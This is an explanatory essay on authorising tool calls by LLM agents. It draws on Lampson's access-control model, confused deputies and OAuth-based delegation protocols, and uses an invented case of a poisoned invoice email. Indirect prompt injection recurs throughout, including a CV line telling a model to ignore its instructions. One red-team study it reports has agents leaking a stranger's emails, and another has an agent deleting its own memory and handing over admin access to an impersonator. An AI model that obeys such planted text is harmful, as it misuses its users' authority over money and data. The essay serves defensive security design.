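# Authorising tool use by LLM agents that cannot be authenticated as principals

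## What does access control assume about whoever makes a request?

Access control is the part of computer security that decides which requests a system carries out. When a bank's server receives a request to move money, or a file server receives a request to open a salary sheet, software must decide whether to allow that request from that source. The basic model dates from the shared mainframes of the early 1970s, where people with different rights ran programs on one machine.

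LLM agents are a much newer source of requests. In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses and calls tools in a loop, reading each result before the next step. The tools take actions such as sending mail, changing records and paying bills. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, and a growing share of those tools act on the world. The text that leads an agent to make a call may come from its user, its operator (the organisation that configured it), or a stranger whose email it opened. Identity systems can establish which software sent the call, but the older model has no step for determining whose instruction the call carries out.

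### Principals, and three jobs around a guard

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), the computer scientist Butler Lampson models access control as a guard between incoming requests and a protected object. The guard uses information about who made the request and who may do what to the object. It then forwards or refuses the request and logs its decision. In his lecture slides *Practical Principles for Computer Security* (2006), Lampson writes the rules as rows of principal, operation and object. One sample row lets Jones pay invoice 432 from account Q34.

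A principal is an entity to which a system attributes requests and grants rights, such as a person, a service or an organisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper that established much of the field's vocabulary, also calls it the unit of accountability. Principals need not match people one to one. Someone in charge of valuable data may do everyday work under a second principal that has no access to that data, so that an accident there does not harm it. A committee may hold one principal that no member can use alone.

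Three jobs surround the guard:

- Authentication establishes which principal a request comes from. Lampson's version of the question is "Who said that?"
- Authorisation decides whether to allow the request.
- Audit records the guard's decisions, so that someone can later work out what happened and why.

Authentication, authorisation and audit can fail separately. If a thief learns Jones's password, authentication fails, and authorisation then correctly applies Jones's permissions to the thief. If the real Jones can pay any invoice from any account because nobody narrowed the rule, authentication has worked but authorisation is too permissive. Lampson observes that this second fault tends to last, because people with too little access complain at once, while excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. Audit can fail even when the guard decides correctly, if the log omits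 what an investigator would need. Audit exists partly because the other two fail, and the MIT PDOS course notes *Architecting a secure system* treat it as a way to limit damage, since a host will often allow requests it should have refused.

The separation between authentication and authorisation also applies to agents. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a valid token shows which agent is calling, but not whether that agent may take this action for this person and this task.

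Writing rules for one person at a time becomes tedious, so administrators write rules that cover many people. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as accounts clerk, and gives them to whoever holds the role. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on properties of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances, such as a department, an amount or the time of day.

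### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program he liked. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running it may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must always run so that requests cannot get round it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

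The panel found that the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the day, did not meet these conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. The whole operating system could not be treated as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

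Saltzer and Schroeder turned the same thinking into eight design principles, two of which matter most here. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. It also calls for caution in reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since. *Least privilege* requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Its main use is to limit the damage from accidents and errors without anyone having to predict them.

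Saltzer and Schroeder state that complete mediation implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". Anderson's report also states that the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, and that the means of achieving this lie outside the concept.

### The step from identity to intent

In Saltzer and Schroeder's account, a person logs in by naming a principal and proving the right to use it, usually with a password. The system then labels every process in that session with the principal's identifier and holds the principal accountable for everything those processes do. When a process later makes a request, the system checks the label but not whether the person wanted that particular action.

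Some systems use capabilities instead of labels. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The guard checks only the token. Saltzer and Schroeder concede that this weakens the link to an accountable person, because the guard has no information about how the program obtained its token.

Both designs assume that the authenticated party intends the request it sends. Nobody lists this assumption among the design principles, but it connects two common definitions of authentication. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as proof that a claimant possesses and controls something bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines it as determining who is responsible for a request, which is a much stronger claim. Getting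 from the first definition to the second requires assuming that whoever controls the key also intends every request sent with it.

For a person typing commands into a program whose behaviour its developers have fixed in code, this is a fair bet. Even so, security researchers knew early on that it could fail. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about borrowed programs: anyone who runs another person's program under his own principal hands it everything he is allowed to do. Their remedy was to run the borrowed program in a separate compartment with rights of its own. Lampson lists, among the basic vulnerabilities, careless or hostile parties who give bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and he adds that the instructions can cascade through several gullible layers. (A program that someone without authority leads into using its own legitimate authority is known as a confused deputy.)

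Cross-site request forgery is a version of this problem on the web. In NIST's example, a customer has a bank's site open in one browser window and clicks a malicious link in an email. The browser then sends the bank a transfer request inside the customer's genuine session, and if the site is vulnerable, the transfer goes through. The bank has identified the customer correctly, but the customer didn't know he was requesting anything.

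### How an agent comes to call a tool

This can happen to an agent without a malicious link, because reading other people's text is part of its normal work.

1. The host, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text for the model to process: the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. This text is the model's context.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments.
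3. The host executes the call, using whatever credentials it holds. The model has no means of executing anything itself.
4. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

The user who asked, the model that picked the action, the host that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four different entities. Surapani and colleagues attribute the strain on the classical principles to this separation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) contrasts agents with conventional software, in which developers set the possible sequences of calls in code and keep that logic apart from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence of calls while running, from a context that mixes instructions with outside material.

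This makes both of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles harder to apply. Least privilege requires someone to know which permissions a job needs, but an agent can reach the same goal by several routes that need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent may produce the same report by processing records locally or by sending them to a hosted service, but processing them locally takes less authority. Complete mediation requires someone to identify each protected operation, but one action by an agent may set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services.

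An attacker can get in at the fourth step, through untrusted text. Untrusted text is any content in the model's context written by someone with no right to direct the agent, such as a web page or an incoming email. Indirect prompt injection is untrusted text that causes an agent to act on the writer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when people assumed that attackers would type to the model directly. They planted prompts in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems. They showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other software, and attributed the problem to these applications blurring the line between data and instructions.

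*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The CV contains a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and call this candidate the best fit. If the model only writes summaries, the employer gets a bad summary, but if it can call tools, the candidate's line may cause it to take an action. Surapani and colleagues note the same problem with an email inbox, which is a resource the agent needs permission to read and also supplies the adversary's instructions.

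The agent usually needs the untrusted text, so removing it is seldom an option. An agent that handles invoices, for example, has to use information from them. Zhou and Zhang instead propose that a retrieved document may supply facts for a decision without gaining the right to approve anything.

### Maria's invoices

Take an invented case. Maria, an accounts clerk, asks an agent to pay this week's invoices. The agent has four tools. It can read her mail, look up suppliers in the company ledger (which lists each supplier's bank account and the amount the company has recorded as owed), pay an account, and send mail. The company sets a limit of €5,000 on any one payment. One of the invoice emails contains planted instructions, and Maria has not opened it; she asked the agent so that she would not have to. Depending on what the planted text contains and how the model responds to it, the agent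 might make any of these calls:

| Call | Tool | Recipient | Amount or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay an account | A supplier listed in the ledger | €1,200, the recorded amount |
| B | Pay an account | A new account named in the email | €1,200 |
| C | Pay an account | A supplier listed in the ledger | €4,800, an inflated figure from the email, below the payment limit |
| D | Send mail | An address named in the email | The company ledger |

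Maria wants A and none of the others. The host would send all four with the same credentials, during a session she opened. B differs from A only in the account, C differs only in the amount, and D moves no money. The money in C goes to a genuine supplier, so its likely author is a dishonest supplier or someone who can draw on that supplier's account.

These cases are plausible. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes B almost exactly. A hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice makes a company's assistant replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on defences, describes a case similar to C. A user asks an agent to pay the exact amount in an invoice file, the file-reading tool returns a false notice that exact amounts are blocked, and the agent pays 9,999 instead. Both are illustrative scenarios and don't show how often such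 attacks work. In tests reported in *Render Before Reading* (2026), an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's goal added at the bottom succeeded on some tasks against several commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

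## In what sense can an LLM agent not be authenticated as a principal?

Suppose the company's payment server receives call B, the €1,200 payment to an account that appears only in the email. The server can verify that the company's agent software sent the call and that Maria's login opened the session. It can't determine whether the call carries out Maria's request or the instruction planted in the email, because the model had both texts in its context and the call contains only a tool name, an account and an amount.

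An agent can be a principal in the ordinary sense that a server can recognise it, log its requests and give it rights. But the credentials on a call don't establish that Maria wants that particular call made, so a server that treats it as her request relies on an assumption.

### The container and the content

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that every current mechanism authenticates the container of an agent's identity (a token, a certificate or a signed description of the agent) but not its content. The content is the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the prompt that sets its mandate, and the intent behind its next tool call. An agent with valid credentials can therefore act outside its mandate immediately after passing the check.

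Part of the difficulty is that "the agent's identity" can refer to four things:

- The model: the trained weights, which thousands of deployments may share.
- The configured agent: a model plus its standing instructions and tools.
- The workload: one running process on one machine.
- The delegation: the authority that a person or organisation has passed to the agent.

Some of the content is easier to check than the container argument implies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters (a short value that changes if they change) into its identity document, so that an altered model loses its identity. An operator could hash the standing instructions too. This would detect a swapped model or edited instructions, but it wouldn't help Maria, because calls A to D can all come from the same model under the same instructions. The difference is in the email, and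 her agent is supposed to read email.

The remaining difficulty is the intent behind the agent's next call. Otsuka and colleagues emphasise that models are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This makes agents harder to predict, but removing it would not solve the problem, because a perfectly repeatable model that was misled by the planted invoice would be misled by it every time. For access control, it is enough to ask whose text led to the call and whether that person had the right to direct the agent, so the argument does not depend on whether models have intentions.

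### Which inference fails

A logic from 1992 shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, devised it to work out who is responsible for a request that has passed through several machines and programs. It needs three expressions, in which A and B are principals and *s* is a statement such as "pay this invoice":

- *A says s* means that the system may proceed as though A had made the statement. A need not be present, and may never have seen it.
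- *A speaks for B*, written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says something, the system can believe that B says it too.
- *A quoting B*, written A | B, means that A says that B says something. B may not have said it, since A could be mistaken or lying.

People never make statements to a computer directly in this logic. Only channels do, such as a keyboard line, a network connection or an encryption key. The system attributes a statement to a person by finding a channel that speaks for her, and the central rule is:

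(A ⇒ B) and (A says *s*) together imply (B says *s*).

A principal can also let another principal speak for her by saying so, which Lampson and colleagues call a handoff.

Now take call B. Let K be the key with which the host signs its calls. If Maria has handed all her authority to the host, the payment server can reason like this:

1. K says "pay €1,200 to the new account". The signature is valid.
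2. K ⇒ Host. The company's certificate vouches for the key.
3. Therefore Host says "pay €1,200 to the new account".
4. Host ⇒ Maria. She handed over her authority when she logged in.
5. Therefore Maria says "pay €1,200 to the new account".

Each conclusion follows from the rules, but the last one is false because line 4 is a false premise. Lampson and colleagues say a principal should have reason to believe that only she can send messages on a channel before she lets it speak for her. They test a channel's integrity by whether the receiver knows the possible senders. The key K passes because only the host holds it. But what the host sends depends on the model's output, and Maria, her suppliers, anyone who has her email address and the operator can all put text in the model's input. Stronger cryptography on K would not prevent any of them from doing so.

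The logic allows the host to label its statements by source. Several speakers can share one channel if the sender attaches a name to each statement, which creates subchannels such as K | Maria and K | Email. The host can label its inputs this way, since ordinary code can track which text came from the mail tool. However, the model takes in all of that text and produces one tool call, which doesn't show which passages determined it. The host could ask the model to name the source, but the planted text can influence that answer too, so when the host quotes Maria, it might be mistaken.

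Lampson and colleagues also define delegation, which is more limited than a full handoff. Maria can authorise the compound principal *Host for Maria*. The host then makes requests under that name by quoting her, and the server's access list can give the compound principal fewer rights than Maria has. The record of each request is more accurate because it names both parties instead of Maria alone. However, the host still supplies the quotation, so a misled host can misquote her.

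Another option is to limit "speaks for" to certain statements, such as requests to read one file. The company could let the host speak for Maria only on payments to suppliers in the ledger. That would stop call B but not call C, the inflated payment to a genuine supplier. Such a limit reduces what a misled host can request, but it gives the server no information about who misled the host.

### Hardy's compiler

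Programs were being misled in this way long before language models existed. The standard example is a story from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he called nearly true. It concerns a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler is a program that translates other people's code into a form the machine can run.

1. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
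2. Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language. They had the compiler write these to a file named STAT in SYSX, and to permit this they gave the compiler a licence to write any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output.
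5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had its own licence to write the statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but no way to tell the operating system which one applied to a given write. He rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse files in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. Refusing BILL by name isn't enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more.

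Call B has the same structure:

| | Tymshare's compiler | Maria's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program with authority | The compiler | The host and its model |
| Authority it holds | A licence to write in SYSX | Credentials to pay from the company's account |
| What the outsider supplies | A file name | An account number in an email |
| What the guard checks | The licence | The credentials |
| Result | Lost billing records | €1,200 in the wrong account |

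The compiler's problem was easier to repair than the agent's. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. This worked for the compiler because its programmers knew, at each line of code, whose purpose the write served. (Hardy still disliked it, since some programs turned out to need more than two authorities.) An agent's code doesn't mark which actions serve Maria and which serve the attacker who wrote the email, so the model would have to choose the authority after reading the attacker's text.

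Hardy's own solution was to use capabilities. A user would give the compiler one of these tokens for the output file instead of its name, and a user without rights to BILL would have none to give. In Maria's case, whoever wrote the email can include an account number but cannot supply the right to pay it. If the host holds payment capabilities only for accounts in the ledger, call B fails. To stop call C, each capability would also have to fix the amount.

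### Who is talking to the model?

An agent may also be unable to authenticate the people who send it messages. Some claim to be its owner, its developer or the finance director, and if the host leaves the model to verify these claims, the model has only the messages as evidence.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in a live setting in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). They ran each agent on its own virtual machine and gave it an email account, persistent memory, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The aim was to find which failures can happen, so the results can't be used to estimate how often they do.

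The agents complied with most requests from strangers that did not look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent he did not own to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the email itself.

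A researcher impersonated the agent's owner by changing only his Discord display name. The agent refused his first attempt, in a channel where it had already dealt with him, because it noticed that his user ID had not changed. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no history there, accepted him as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files on his instructions, and reassigned administrative access.

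Part of this problem can be fixed. Discord had authenticated the account correctly, and the user ID was available in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions, and a host could go further and compare IDs in ordinary code before a message reaches the model. The researchers consider the rest of the problem structural, because a model processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (the units into which it divides text). They conclude that it therefore cannot reliably authenticate an instruction. Their case studies alone don't prove this, and the agents refused several attacks. But a model that usually refuses impostors gives a weaker guarantee than checking an account ID.

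In one of the refusals, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the story and confirmed their judgement by asking the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine. This check was weak because a thief in control of that account would also have answered yes. The agents also turned down every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have regained access to the agents.

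In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) studied what happens when a model sets the test of a user's identity. They told five models, without evidence, that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted the claim. They then asked for ten questions that only a real developer could answer, prepared answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge without using the target model, and asked it for a verdict.

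Claude refused to set a test, saying it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT set one but concluded that the answers showed knowledge and could not verify identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 both returned "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Llama 3.2, an older model that Abbas and Xu ran locally, also accepted the claim, then described internal settings it had no demonstrated means of observing. The same model had written the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and graded the result, and no outside evidence of identity entered the conversation.

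The false verdicts did not give the user any more access. When asked whether "Verified" changed the user's access, Qwen and Mistral answered no, and Llama still refused to give out keys or server names. This is limited reassurance, because Abbas and Xu tested chat conversations, not agents with tools, and they report no repeat trials. They say the danger arises in the next step, when an application saves a summary containing "role: developer, status: verified" and another component treats it as fact. Under their rule, only an authenticator outside the model may create or change an identity record, and each record should name its issuer and expiry date. For Maria's company, this means that an email claiming to come from the finance director must not gain the director's authority just because the model classified it as genuine.

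### The case for agents as first-class principals

Many people who build identity systems, by contrast, want each agent to be a first-class principal, with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, as an employee has. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to software agents. Microsoft recommends giving every agent a dedicated identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. Makers of authorisation software also favour this approach, including OpenFGA, whose system stores permissions as relationships between users, agents and resources.

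The case made by Otsuka and colleagues is strongest against current practice. They cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Others let agents use a person's login. If Maria's agent uses her password, all four calls are logged as hers, and the agent has all her permissions in every system she can access. If it misbehaves, the company can stop it only by locking her out too.

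Giving an agent its own identity helps with all of this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, objects to shared credentials because they destroy accountability, which matters most in fields such as finance. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* says a company should delegate permissions to an agent explicitly rather than copy the user's, so that it can limit the agent to one workspace or tool and revoke the agent's access without changing the user's. Microsoft wants logs to record the agent, the role it used, the resource, the action and the user it acted for. It also wants companies to rehearse shutting an agent down.

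A principal is only a unit of accountability, so none of this requires the agent to have understood Maria correctly. Giving the agent its own identity lets administrators attach limits to it. A company that wants to stop the agent from sending mail, and so prevent call D, first needs a way to distinguish the agent from Maria.

The two views are compatible on most practical questions, because the container argument is about what a server may infer from a credential, while the advice from NIST, Microsoft and OpenFGA is mostly about how to issue and limit credentials. Microsoft also warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that "the agent will only do X", instead of hard limits on access.

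They disagree about what a correct identity establishes. NIST's post treats accountability and non-repudiation as aims of good identity practice. Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny having made a request. With a separate identity, the log for call B can establish that the agent sent the payment while acting for Maria. Maria can still truthfully deny that she asked for it. In the 1992 notation, the log supports "Host for Maria says pay" but not "Maria says pay". Security guidance covered by Enterprise Security Tech recommends a distinct identity for every agent, and also describes compromised agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log. A distinct identity does not prevent that, because the legitimate agent makes the payment.

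They also disagree about whether to build on today's identity standards. NIST's post presents those standards as the base for agent protocols, while Otsuka and colleagues want infrastructure designed from first principles. The evidence here favours a less drastic change than starting again. Existing methods do identify software, and the 1992 logic could already name an agent and its user together. A reliable link from a particular call back to someone entitled to ask for it is still missing, and a new kind of certificate for agents would not supply one.

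In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock takes a middle position that keeps the benefits of identity without treating a valid credential as proof of what the user wanted. The credential names the agent, the person it acts for and the task. The system does not trust the run, so it checks each action separately against what that task permits. Silverlock would let a system's guess about the agent's intent inform a risk decision, but warns that an attacker can shape the guess through the same text that misleads the agent.

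### Phished employees and strangers' code

One objection is that employees can be fooled too, yet they are still given logins, so being deceivable cannot by itself disqualify a principal. Employees pay fake invoices, and NIST's post describes attackers who send so many login prompts that the victim eventually approves one. Shapira and colleagues remark that the agents' circular check with the owner's Discord account resembles how a typical user with little security awareness behaves.

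The objection is right about logins, so the claim should be only that a valid credential on an agent's call is weak evidence of what its user wants. The evidence is stronger for a human user, though never conclusive. If Maria had opened the invoice herself, she could have phoned the supplier on a number she already had, and the company could later have asked her what she believed she was approving. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study often had no trusted party to consult outside the platforms under suspicion. Agents are also easy to copy, so a planted text that works on one may well work on every other agent with the same model and set-up.

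Web browsers raise a harder objection, because they routinely run strangers' code without giving it access to the user's bank account. They do this by tracking where code came from. A browser assigns each page an origin, made up of the protocol, the site's name and a port number, and it generally stops a script from one origin from reading pages that belong to another. The browser's own code applies these labels, and the script cannot choose them.

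Lampson and colleagues described a similar precaution for whole programs. A machine computes a fingerprint of a program before running it and looks for a certificate that vouches for it. If it finds none, it can run the program under the identity "unknown", which can access only objects whose owners have explicitly allowed unknown programs. The method works only if the stranger's code arrives as a separate program. A planted instruction arrives as data for a program that the company already trusts, so that program's fingerprint stays the same and the machine has no new program to label.

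Cross-site request forgery, the attack in the bank example, exploits a browser's incomplete separation of pages from different origins. The malicious page could not read the bank's pages, but it could make the browser send the bank a request, which made the browser a confused deputy. Websites commonly defend against this by putting a secret value in their own pages and requiring it with every transfer. The defence works because the browser already prevents pages from other origins from reading the secret, so their forged requests fail.

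An agent's host could imitate this by running the model separately on each email, without tools, and labelling the output with its source. That would be enough for summaries. Paying an invoice is harder because some information from the email has to reach the payment, even if only the fact that a particular supplier has sent a bill. Ordinary code outside the model would have to control which values from the email may be used and what they may affect. For instance, it could use the supplier's name to select a ledger entry without letting the account number in the email replace the one recorded there.

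## What do identity and delegation protocols prove about an agent's request?

Call A is the payment Maria wants, €1,200 to a supplier in the ledger. The payment server will act on the call only if the host sends a credential with it. OAuth, a family of standards, lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without her password. Several newer protocols build on OAuth, and each lets the payment server verify something more about the call. Depending on how the company sets up these protocols, calls B and C can still pass every check that A passes.

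### Borrowing Maria's login, or acting for her

Giving the agent Maria's own login is called impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both the agent and the person it represents.

An agent can end up impersonating its user in several ways. NIST describes developers who run an agent on their own machine under their own user account, which gives the agent their name and all their access. An agent could also ask the user for a password through elicitation, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) feature for requesting more input partway through a task. MCP's rules warn against this.

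Delegation is also easier to arrange inside a company than on the open web. A shop has no control over the agents its customers use, and if a customer has shared her password with an agent, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from her. FIDO, which develops login standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

Some agents have no particular user to name. Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of a company called KloudStax, draws the line in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) between a job for the business and a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets from every customer does a job for the business, so it runs under its own identity alone. An agent that works for one engineer also has its own identity, but each of its requests carries the engineer's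 identity too, and it can do only what the permissions of both cover. For Maria's agent that means:

rights for the request = (Maria's rights) ∩ (the agent's rights)

If Maria can open payroll records and the agent can't, the agent's request for them fails even though her name is on it.

### One token exchange, step by step

OAuth Token Exchange is a standard way to obtain a credential that names both parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. In Maria's company it could work like this:

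1. Maria logs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, gives the host a token that identifies her.
2. The host asks the authorisation server for a new token. It submits Maria's token as the *subject token* and one of its own as the *actor token*. It also names the service it wants to reach and the access it wants there.
3. The authorisation server verifies both tokens and consults the company's rules on whether this agent may act for Maria. If it may, the server signs a new token and returns it.
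4. The host attaches the new token to the payment call.
5. The payment server verifies the signature, checks the token's contents and processes the payment.

The new token is a short signed list of statements, called claims:

| Claim | Value in this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Maria | The person the agent acts for |
| `act` (actor) | Invoice agent | The party making the request |
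| `aud` (audience) | Payment server | The service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | Create payments | The kind of access |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:10 | The time from which servers must refuse the token |

RFC 8693 supports impersonation as well, in which case the token has no `act` claim and names only Maria.

Suppose the model reads the planted email at 10:04 and produces call B. The host attaches the token, and every line of the table is still true. The agent is acting under Maria's delegation, it has reached the right server before the deadline, and it is creating a payment. Call C passes for the same reasons, since €4,800 is below the company's limit. Call D would fail with this token because the mail server isn't the token's audience. But the company also lets the agent send mail, so the host can obtain a second token for the mail server and use it to make call D.

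A shorter expiry would hardly help, because it limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, whereas the planted email takes effect within seconds, through the agent that legitimately holds the token. The authorisation server can't catch the problem in step 3 either. RFC 8693 lets the server decide by its own rules whether to issue a token, and in this example the server decides before the model has chosen any payment, so it has no account number to check.

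### What the other protocols add

In step 2 the host had to prove its identity. It can do this with a workload identity, a cryptographic identity issued to running software rather than to a person. SPIFFE is an open specification for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE component on the machine inspects the running program from outside, for example to check which packaged copy of the software it started from. If the program matches a registered entry, it receives a short-lived certificate that SPIRE renews automatically. This removes the need to keep a permanent key in a configuration file, one of the places where NIST finds unprotected keys. WIMSE is a newer IETF effort to make workload identities usable across several systems.

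The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *agentic identity and access control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking both again at every critical operation. Like a hash of the model's parameters, this would detect that an agent had been altered, but not that it had been misled.

A workload identity alone doesn't protect the token that the host receives. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which a thief can often use as easily as the owner can. Flanagan compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) ties the token to a cryptographic key. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the host's public key in the token. With every call, the host uses the matching private key to sign a short statement containing the request type, the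 service's address, the time and a unique identifier. Someone who steals only the token can't produce that statement because they don't have the private key.

The signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the account and the amount. In September 2026 the IETF's OAuth group discussed an alternative based on HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that can also cover the body. Flanagan cautions that discussion in the group doesn't make a proposal a standard. Even if the group adopts it, signing the body only prevents others from changing the payment on its way to the server, and in call B the account number is already the attacker's when the host signs.

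Companies can also keep credentials in a proxy that attaches them to outgoing calls, so the agent never holds them. Thakker recommended this and short-lived credentials to Help Net Security, but said neither stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. He calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The proxy therefore needs its own limits, such as a list of permitted destinations. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

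Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) address a different weakness, which is that the scope "create payments" is too broad. The host can instead send a structured description of the access it wants, including the supplier's account and the amount of €1,200. If the authorisation server grants exactly that, the payment server can refuse B because the account doesn't match and C because the amount doesn't match.

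This standard comes closest to distinguishing Maria's payment calls, but the result depends on where the payment details come from. If ordinary code takes them from the ledger before the model opens any email, the token describes call A. If the host requests a token only after the model has picked a payment, the request may specify the attacker's account, and the authorisation server may return a precise and valid token for call B.

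An opinion piece, Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, describes a safer order of events. In its hypothetical example, an employee called Emily asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. The workflow takes her identity from her login session and finds the dashboard in a catalogue limited to what she may discover. It shows her the exact request and, once she confirms, records the agent, her account, the dashboard and permission to submit a single request for viewing access. Emily's request is simpler than Maria's because it doesn't depend on a stranger's document.

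Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, are for requests that pass through several services. The payment server might call a currency service and then a gateway to the bank. When the request first arrives, a token service issues a short-lived signed token recording the user, the calling software and the details of the transaction. Every later service can verify the token, so the gateway would detect it if a compromised currency service changed €1,200 to €12,000 in the token. But if the host submits call B at the start, each service receives an accurate, signed description of call B.

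MCP has its own authorisation rules, built on OAuth. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) analyses the revision dated 28 July 2026. Under these rules, the server that offers a tool validates tokens outside the client's model, so planted text can't make it accept an invalid token. The host must also specify which server a token is for, using Resource Indicators (RFC 8707), so a token for the mail tool won't work at the payment tool. The rules don't narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another, and they don't record who delegated to whom along the chain.

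The protocols differ in maturity as well as in what they let a server check:

| Protocol | Status in late 2026 | What the payment server can verify | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | IETF standard | The agent may act for Maria within a scope, until a set time | Whether she wants this payment |
| SPIFFE | Open industry specification | Which running program is calling | Whose text shaped the call |
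| WIMSE | Still in development | Which program is calling, across several systems | Whose text shaped the call |
| DPoP | IETF standard | The sender holds the key tied to the token | Why the key holder sent the call |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF standard | The payment matches the details in the token | Who supplied those details |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF draft | The details match those recorded at the start | Whether they were right at the start |
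| MCP authorisation rules | Published specification that follows the OAuth 2.1 draft | The token is meant for this server | Whether the user or a tool result prompted the call |

### Adapting the protocols to agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect (a login protocol built on OAuth) with credentials for agents. An identity token represents the user, a second token describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A service that has never dealt with Maria's company could then verify that a particular person authorised a particular agent, and under what limits. The paper also suggests translating users' plain-language limits into formal permissions that an auditor can inspect.

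This gives a service someone to hold responsible, but it is weaker evidence about individual calls, because Maria would approve the delegation before the agent opened her mail. Zhou and Zhang observe that the records from authenticated delegation and similar proposals support an authorisation decision, but services still have to enforce the limits.

In an October 2025 white paper, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, wrote that existing OAuth frameworks can handle simple agents. The harder questions it raised are how to delegate authority to highly autonomous agents and how to manage their access at scale. In a follow-up prepared for NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained results that people and agents expect from identity infrastructure, which is still maturing, and what organisations have implemented.

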